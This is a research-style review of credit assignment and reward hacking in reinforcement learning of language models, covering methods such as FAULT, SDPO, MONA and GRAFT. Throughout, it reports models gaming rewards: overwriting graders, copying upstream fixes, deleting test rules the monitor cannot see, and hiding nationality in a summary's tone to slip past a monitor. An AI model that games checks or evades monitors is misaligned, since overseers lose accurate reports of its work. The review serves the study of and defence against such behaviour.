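1. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol reads some of the model's attempts and lists the errors in each, with the type of error, the step and an exact quotation. A program checks the quotation against the step, and the model learns to write diagnoses in the same form.
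2. During reinforcement learning, the model diagnoses each of its own attempts after seeing whether it succeeded.
3. A statistical model compares successes and failures at the same task. Error types that are more common in failures get a higher price, and types that don't predict failure cost nothing.
4. Each attempt gets a limited penalty, which FAULT divides among the steps with errors according to their prices.

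The limit keeps the penalty smaller than the gap between success and failure. The tokens of the diagnosis receive no reward or penalty, because otherwise the model could learn to report fewer errors. The weight given to each error still reflects only correlation, so an error that mostly happens once an attempt is already going badly could get a high weight without causing any failures.

FAULT can learn from groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, as long as the diagnosed errors differ. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, FAULT could learn from 95 percent of groups, compared with 41 percent for GRPO. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and GiGPO is an earlier method that compares steps taken in the same or a similar situation.

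| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| GRPO, after learning to diagnose | 71.6 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO, after learning to diagnose | 80.6 | 83.5 | 46.5 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |

More than half of FAULT's advantage over plain GRPO on ALFWorld came from the first stage, in which the model learned from a much stronger one. The rest seems to come from better credit assignment, although on WebShop FAULT also trained on a more detailed final score than the other methods. On the search questions, which take fewer steps, FAULT did worse than plain GRPO when both started from the same point.

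FAULT also located errors better than GiGPO, but far from perfectly. An AI judge marked the decisive error in each failed attempt, and the researchers checked how high that step ranked when each method's penalties were sorted by size. On a scale where 1 means the marked step always ranked first, FAULT scored 0.49, GiGPO 0.30 and random ranking 0.27.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) labels each step of an agent's attempt as necessary or redundant instead of giving it a numerical score. It does this because true numerical credit is practically impossible to obtain, but one can check in hindsight whether a step was needed.

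### Written feedback in place of a number

Karpathy complained that reinforcement learning lacks the review a person would do after solving a problem. Many environments already provide material for such a review. A failed program may return an error message, a line number and the input that caused the crash, but ordinary training reduces all of this to a score of 0.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message itself. After a failed attempt, they show the model the feedback and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that solution. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes over its old one and recalculates how probable each token is, now that it has the extra information. The advantage of a token is

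$$A_t = \log\frac{\text{probability with the feedback}}{\text{probability without it}}.$$

In one example, the model has to write a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is not to include n. If that feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1, "+ 1" gets an advantage of −2.2, while tokens whose probability hasn't changed get zero. GRPO would penalise every token in the answer equally. The method takes little extra compute because the model only rereads the text.

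The researchers tested the method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), on 131 contest programming problems with Qwen3-8B. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2 percent. SDPO matched that version's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers used half of each problem's tests for training and all of them for validation, so these figures seem to measure progress on the same problems, not on new ones.

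A further experiment separated the effects of written feedback and finer credit. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO but did worse than with separate values. The written feedback therefore helped on its own, and finer credit added to the gain.

With SDPO, a model can also learn from a problem before solving it. On programming problems that the original model almost never solved in 64 tries, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

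SDPO depends on the model's ability to recognise its mistakes. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. On science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, where successful attempts served as the feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6, but GRPO scored higher on biology. Hübotter and colleagues also note that SDPO's advantages are biased, because they measure what the model would have written with hindsight, not how each token affects the score. Training eventually broke down when the reviewer was always the latest version of the model, so they let the reviewer change only slowly.

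*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) instead has the model write a second attempt after reading a critique, then trains it to give the improved answer on its first attempt.

### Step scorers are proxies too

The main objection to step-by-step credit is that it usually adds another imperfect score for the policy to exploit. Karpathy raised this objection with Patel about the AI judges that companies are trying out as step scorers, citing the judge that gave "dhdhdhdh" a high score. A developer can train the judge to give this string a zero, but the retrained judge will still give high scores to other strings that don't deserve them. Karpathy guessed that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He wasn't sure whether repeated repairs would eventually make the flaws too rare to find.

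DeepSeek gave similar reasons for leaving process reward models out of R1. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels are too expensive at scale. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the process. DeepSeek did use learned models of human preferences for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

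Later experiments support these worries. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training against an ordinary process reward model led to reward hacking in every policy tried, even when the trainers also checked final answers on 10 percent of the data. A process reward model trained without step labels led to a milder form in Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to write one correct step and stop. Each solution's reward was close to its lowest step score, so stopping after one safe step avoided the risk that a later step would lower the reward. Checking some of the answers didn't reliably improve the results or delay the hacking.

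Verma argues that training a model to match a fixed, stronger teacher, token by token, leaves no learned scorer to exploit, though a bad teacher can still do harm. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a case. The teacher gave high marks to a few of the student's pathological responses. These were rare at first, but training made them common and the student collapsed. It recovered when the researchers excluded such responses from training.

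In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) come closest to comparing the timing of scores on long tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks from 43 films, and tested them on 81 tasks from six other films. One copy received only a final score. For two others, Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored every turn, and the update added half of the normalised turn score to the usual advantage. They kept the turn scores for all 50 updates in one of these two copies and phased them out between updates 20 and 30 in the other.

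The longest tasks, called Fine Cut, involve sound and transitions and took the untrained model 87 turns on average.

| Training | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Final score only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores throughout | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores phased out | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With permanent turn scores, the model learned to keep inspecting the film and calling tools, which the judge scored highly, and it often ran out of turns before delivering anything. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for the model trained with only a final score. After update 30, its turn scores kept rising while its final scores fell, roughly as Karpathy guessed.

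Phasing out the turn scores kept much of the early benefit. Fine Cut scores ended 45 percent higher than when training used a final score alone, but the three shorter types of task gained little or nothing. In the untrained model's Fine Cut attempts, the judge rated 17 percent of turns as good and 36 percent as bad, a more even mixture than in the other tasks. This may explain why the model learned less from a single final score there.

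The evidence is limited because the researchers chose when to phase out the scores after seeing the other run go wrong, and because an AI judge also gave the final scores for Fine Cut. That judge was at least a different model, so the policy couldn't gain simply by exploiting the same flaws twice.

Zhao and colleagues also tried self-distillation with a fixed teacher and no reward. When the teacher had reference answers, the model barely changed, scoring 0.277. When it had written suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044 and the model nearly stopped reasoning. These failures show that a separate target for every token doesn't guarantee learning. They don't directly contradict SDPO's results, because SDPO used much shorter tasks and a teacher that improved along with the model.

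### Process, outcome and mixed rewards in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared five mixtures of process and outcome reward in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

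| Share of the reward based on steps | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 0% (outcome only) | 53.8% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 100% (process only) | 63.7% |

The process reward did 10 points better, but credit for individual steps doesn't explain the gain, because the trainers added up the step marks into one number per attempt and GRPO applied that number to every token. The comparison instead shows the value of partial credit, which can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt when both have the wrong answer. The process reward also used more information, since it was based on comparing the model's work with a full written solution.

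The effect on the reasoning is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, process rewards produced more valid steps. But in a detailed check of 45 problems, only 22 percent of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 percent for the outcome-only model and 56 percent before training. The model trained on a mixture with 90 percent process reward did best, at 60 percent.

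Palandye and colleagues suggest that the 10 percent mixture did badly because the two rewards conflicted, but chance could also explain the result. Verma found that repeated runs of the same training typically differed by about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, a reliable test needs about 16 runs of each method to detect a 5-point difference and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference. If other experiments vary as much, most have far too few runs to confirm gains as small as OAR's.

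Verma's guide, released in November 2026, still calls an outcome reward spread over the whole attempt the "workhorse" of this kind of training. Verma worked with one or a few GPUs, so the guide isn't evidence of what the largest companies do. But its advice fits the results of the film-editing and FAULT experiments, which covered tasks of different lengths. In both, step-by-step credit helped most on long tasks, while a single final score did about as well or better on the shortest ones.

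## Trials of better scores and of limiting optimisation

Dividing credit more finely doesn't help much when wrong work can still get a good final score. Developers can respond by improving the score or limiting how strongly they optimise for it in training.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker's errors are random, a trainer who knows how common they are can cancel their average effect. Let a be the checker's false-positive rate, b its false-negative rate and J its Youden's index, 1 − a − b. The *backward correction* replaces each score r, which is 0 or 1, with

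$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{J}.$$

With 5 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, J is 0.75. An accepted attempt gets 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. Right attempts pass 80 percent of the time, so their average reward is exactly 1, while wrong attempts average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction also increases random variation in the rewards. If J is only 0.1, the gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail is ten times as large as it would be without the correction.

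Gupta and Joshi describe a second method, the *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected attempts to a small AI verifier. When a checker rejected right answers written in certain formats, the forward correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors that real checkers make, the two corrections raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points in training with reward models, using estimates of the reward models' error rates from labelled examples.

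GRPO scales scores within each group, which would cancel any rescaling, so trainers have to apply these corrections after that step. Even then, if the error rates are the same on every task, the backward correction mostly makes the updates larger, and a higher learning rate would do much the same. The correction should matter more when a KL penalty competes with the reward.

Both corrections assume that every wrong attempt is equally likely to pass, which is far from true when the checker's errors match the model's own mistakes. Suppose the reference answer to one problem is the model's most common wrong answer, so the checker always accepts that answer and always rejects the right one. If the average error rates across all problems are 5 and 10 percent, the backward correction gives the wrong answer a score of 1.12 and the right one −0.06, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer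 slightly more strongly than the uncorrected scores would. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong references of this kind. It failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped.

Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger, but the formula suggests the same problem. In the example with a J of 0.75, a trick that always passes would get a reward of 1.27, more than the average of 1 for right answers.

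Shrinking a harmful update can't reverse its direction, so the method in *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies an update, checks it with a second verifier, or drops it. In a test on GSM8K with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, the aim was to keep harmful updates below 8 percent of those applied. The method applied 41 percent of the proposed updates, and 7.0 percent of these were harmful, compared with about 9.6 percent in a random selection of the same size. The improvement is modest, given that the method discarded more than half of the updates. Guaranteeing the 8 percent limit also requires trusted labels for a sample of updates, and a new sample whenever the verifier or the model's outputs change.

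### Asking a second verifier

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, so one remedy is to have another verifier recheck the rejected answers. TinyV does this with an AI model of 1.5 billion parameters. Because it checks only those answers, each training step takes just 6 percent longer. Gupta and Joshi put the gain in accuracy at 2.6 to 2.8 points. Huang and colleagues tried a similar combination, which gained 2.3 points and took 25.7 percent more training time. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on fixed sets of answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

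The gains from adding a second verifier are probably small because false negatives mostly slow training. A second verifier can also introduce false positives. Suppose the rules reject 10 percent of right answers and accept no wrong ones, and the second verifier then accepts 90 percent of the rejected right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, rises only from 0.90 to 0.94. On a task that the model solves 2 percent of the time, about 71 percent of the accepted attempts would be wrong, up from none. TinyV doesn't report how often its verifier accepts wrong answers.

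Repairing the tests avoids this trade-off and can be cheap. In Zhang's study of short Python problems, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives the audit had predicted. Rajan's automatic repair process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Another project made the graders of tool-using agents more secure, which cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of attempts without reducing real success. However, these repairs fix only the flaws that somebody has looked for.

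### Retraining judges on the answers that fooled them

AI judges need a different repair because nobody can rewrite a neural network's rules by hand. After half of their mathematics runs collapsed, Li and colleagues searched for strings that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives.

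A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. Retraining removed the known weaknesses and made the rest harder to find. That was enough for runs of this length, but a longer run or a policy that explores more might still find them. Zhao and colleagues reduced a judge's acceptance of stock openings to 0.1 percent by training it to reject responses that were cut short, but they didn't train a policy against it. Even when a trusted checker is used regularly, a policy may keep producing a trigger it has learned, as happened in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

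Wu and Tang used the policy's own internal activity to detect cheating. They used pairs of contrasting sentences to extract a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it strongly. This cut the share of attempts in which their small model overwrote its grader from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, and raised the share of problems it solved from 1.2 to 12.0 percent. The improvement was large, but the model still cheated in about a quarter of its attempts.

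### The Qwen team's four verifiers

Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, treats repairing scores as permanent work. The team judges a verifier by three criteria. *Scalability* is whether it is practical to run the verifier on the huge number of attempts that training requires. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intention the score reflects. *Robustness* is whether the score stays faithful on unusual inputs and while a policy is optimising against it.

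The team argues that most verifiers have only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and can consider more of what the user wants, but a policy can learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust but can't mark millions of attempts. This comparison is useful, though the team bases its ratings on argument and doesn't measure the verifiers on a common scale.

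The team tried four kinds of verifier on its own models:

| Work | Verifier | How the team used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Tests, plus a monitor for shortcuts | Reinforcement learning | Solutions without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | AI judge that operates the page | Reinforcement learning, and selecting training examples | With selected examples, a score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84 |
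| Everyday coding | Users' replies | Fine-tuning on recorded conversations | SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% to 59.8% |
| Writing whole programs | AI agent that tests the code | Fine-tuning on selected attempts | Score of 23.5, against 21.6 with randomly chosen attempts |

For web pages, the team first used a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. Policies trained on this kind of score wrote longer and longer code to raise it. The replacement plans a series of clicks and other actions, runs them in a real browser and scores recordings of what happens. Training with it led to better results, and the code did not keep getting longer.

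Excluding opening requests, 3.5 percent of users' replies to the assistant were positive, 20.0 percent were negative and the rest were neutral. Another AI model classified the replies, so the "user as verifier" is partly an AI judge. The fine-tuning method made stretches of work that drew approval more likely and those that drew complaints less likely, which also improves credit assignment.

When judging whole programs, the evaluating agent sometimes fixed the code before marking it or explained away failed tests. Better instructions helped it pick the best of up to four programs 67.4 percent of the time, up from 57.9 percent, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6 percent. The amount of data also mattered more than the agent's choices. Training on all 19,050 attempts, without its selection, gave the best score, 24.8.

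### Penalising shortcuts in bug fixing

The bug-fixing experiment provides the strongest result. The team had removed later code changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, but some attempts still found the original developers' solution. Attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts, so training would have favoured this behaviour. Attempts that tampered with the test set-up passed only 41 percent of the time.

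The team therefore added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including its commands, web requests and edits. The monitor penalises any attempt whose log matches a pattern on a list of suspicious behaviours. An AI reviewer regularly examines recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The next table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The total pass rate is calculated from the other two rows.

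| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points when the model was trained with the monitor. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without it, although that model solved far fewer tasks honestly. The 20-point rise in honest solutions may not all be new ability, because the unmonitored model may have taken shortcuts on bugs it could have fixed.

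A more serious problem with the measurement is that the monitor that penalised shortcuts in training also decided which solutions counted as free of them. If the policy had learned shortcuts that the monitor couldn't detect, the table would count those solutions as shortcut-free. Regular updates to the list make this less likely, but an independent review of the passing attempts would be much better evidence. The monitor also doesn't address patches that pass weak tests without using shortcuts. To reduce that problem, the team used another AI judge to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, which improved results on two of the three benchmarks.

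### Whether every fixed score wears out

The team concludes from these experiments that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve, and that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. Some of its evidence supports this. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while honest solutions fell sharply. The static web-page judge also became misleading as the policy learned to write more code.

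These examples show that two particular scores failed. To test the general claim, the team would need to train one model with a fixed list of shortcuts and another with an updated list, then compare honest success as both models improved. The paper's main experiments compare using a monitor with using none. The work on user feedback and on whole programs used fixed data, so the policy could not adapt to the verifier during training.

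The theoretical support is weaker than it looks. The team cites Skalse and colleagues for the view that reward hacking is inevitable under continued optimisation. Their theorem shows that an imperfect proxy nearly always allows some harmful change of policy, but it doesn't show that training will find that change. The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program does for every possible program. This limits an updated verifier as much as a fixed one, so it gives no reason to prefer updating.

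Some fixed scores seem to stay reliable during training. Zhang found no growth in false positives over 800 training steps, even though the tests had gaps. A checker that adds up numbers correctly doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves, though it stops being useful for training once every attempt passes. The team also counts this as a loss of effectiveness, but developers can solve it by using harder problems with the same checker. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that scores for open-ended work by capable agents need continued inspection and repair. The team's experiments don't settle whether repairs can keep pace with the models.

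### Optimising one step at a time

A trainer can limit how far the policy can pursue a loophole instead of trying to close every one. Early stopping and the KL penalty do this by limiting how much the policy changes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that limits how far ahead rewards count in training.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, distinguish cheating in a single step from *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are needed together to get the undeserved reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that come later, so the policy can learn to prepare a cheat. MONA gives each step credit only for

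$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A},$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code then passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the totals, 1.4 and 1.9, and so favours the trivial tests. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the 0.9 for correctness, so trivial tests gain no advantage. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests, and code from the MONA-trained model did better on tests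 the model had never seen. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

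The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data DeepMind released, that an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of games, while an agent trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

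The overseer must not base its approval on how things turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the policy again hid nationality in the summary. Some popular ways of assigning credit conflict with this rule. VinePPO, for example, values each step by the outcomes that follow it, so it would also reward a step that sets up a later cheat. If the final score is faulty, assigning credit more accurately can make it easier for the policy to learn to exploit the fault.

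### What short-sighted training costs

A policy trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. For example, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not have found that move. Because of this limitation, they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may not be able to evaluate.

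MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. The method works only if developers choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. As with other step scores, the policy can still learn to mislead the overseer about one step, but MONA removes the reward for preparing a cheat over several steps.

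It isn't clear how well MONA works with a realistic overseer. In the grid game, the overseer's advice came from an exact calculation, which Heath replaced with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of games. Heath attributes the low figure to the short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in DeepMind's version. An agent that has hardly learned to play has also had little chance to learn to cheat, so the run doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

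Another way to limit optimisation is to trust the reward less where it seems uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward when several value estimates or simulated human raters disagree among themselves. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in grid games and simulated robot tasks. The method relies on wrong rewards usually being uncertain, so it would not protect against a flaw that all the estimates and raters share.

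### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Most of these remedies try to prevent a policy from learning to cheat. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the policy learn to cheat and then remove that behaviour. Their method, GRAFT, addresses cases where the monitor misses some kinds of cheating. If training penalises only the kinds the monitor detects, the policy may switch to others.

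GRAFT adds two sets of parameters to a model, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt updates only the discardable set. All other attempts update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding detection. After training, the developers remove the discardable set. They also train the model on other tasks with that set switched off, so that the model will work without it.

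The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both its solution and the program that tested it. The monitor could detect when the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but not when it changed the test or the problem in subtler ways. When detected cheating was penalised, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete one of the test's rules instead, which it did in about 26 percent of attempts and which the monitor could not detect.

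With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers removed the discardable parameters, it almost never cheated, and its success rate on an honest version of the puzzle was about 16 points higher than before training. When they removed the same parameters from a model trained without separating the learning, it still cheated about 22 percent of the time, so the separation was necessary.

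GRAFT may have worked partly because the easy, detectable cheat already earned full reward, so the policy had little to gain from finding others. That wouldn't help if subtler cheats earned more reward. The method can also fail if the complete model stops solving tasks honestly, because there is then no good behaviour to learn from. Useful skills may also end up in the discardable parameters. In six toy tasks with a model of only 135 million parameters, GRAFT reduced cheating more than the other methods did, but it often did worse on the intended task than training with a penalty.

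The largest test used Qwen3-32B, but without reinforcement learning. The model learned from recorded coding attempts, half of which contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while a model trained only on honest attempts cheated about 30 percent of the time. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and the differences between them were unclear. The researchers trained only one model with each method. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to separate the learning using the internal differences between honest and cheating solutions, and concludes that this was not precise enough in realistic settings.

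The failure of penalties in the arithmetic puzzle is a reason for caution about the Qwen team's bug-fixing result, but it doesn't refute it. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties lead to evasion and did not measure how often that happens elsewhere. Their monitor also stayed the same throughout training, while the Qwen team kept updating its own. Nobody has yet compared GRAFT with a regularly updated monitor on long coding tasks, where the policy has many more ways to cheat. GRAFT also does not change credit assignment.
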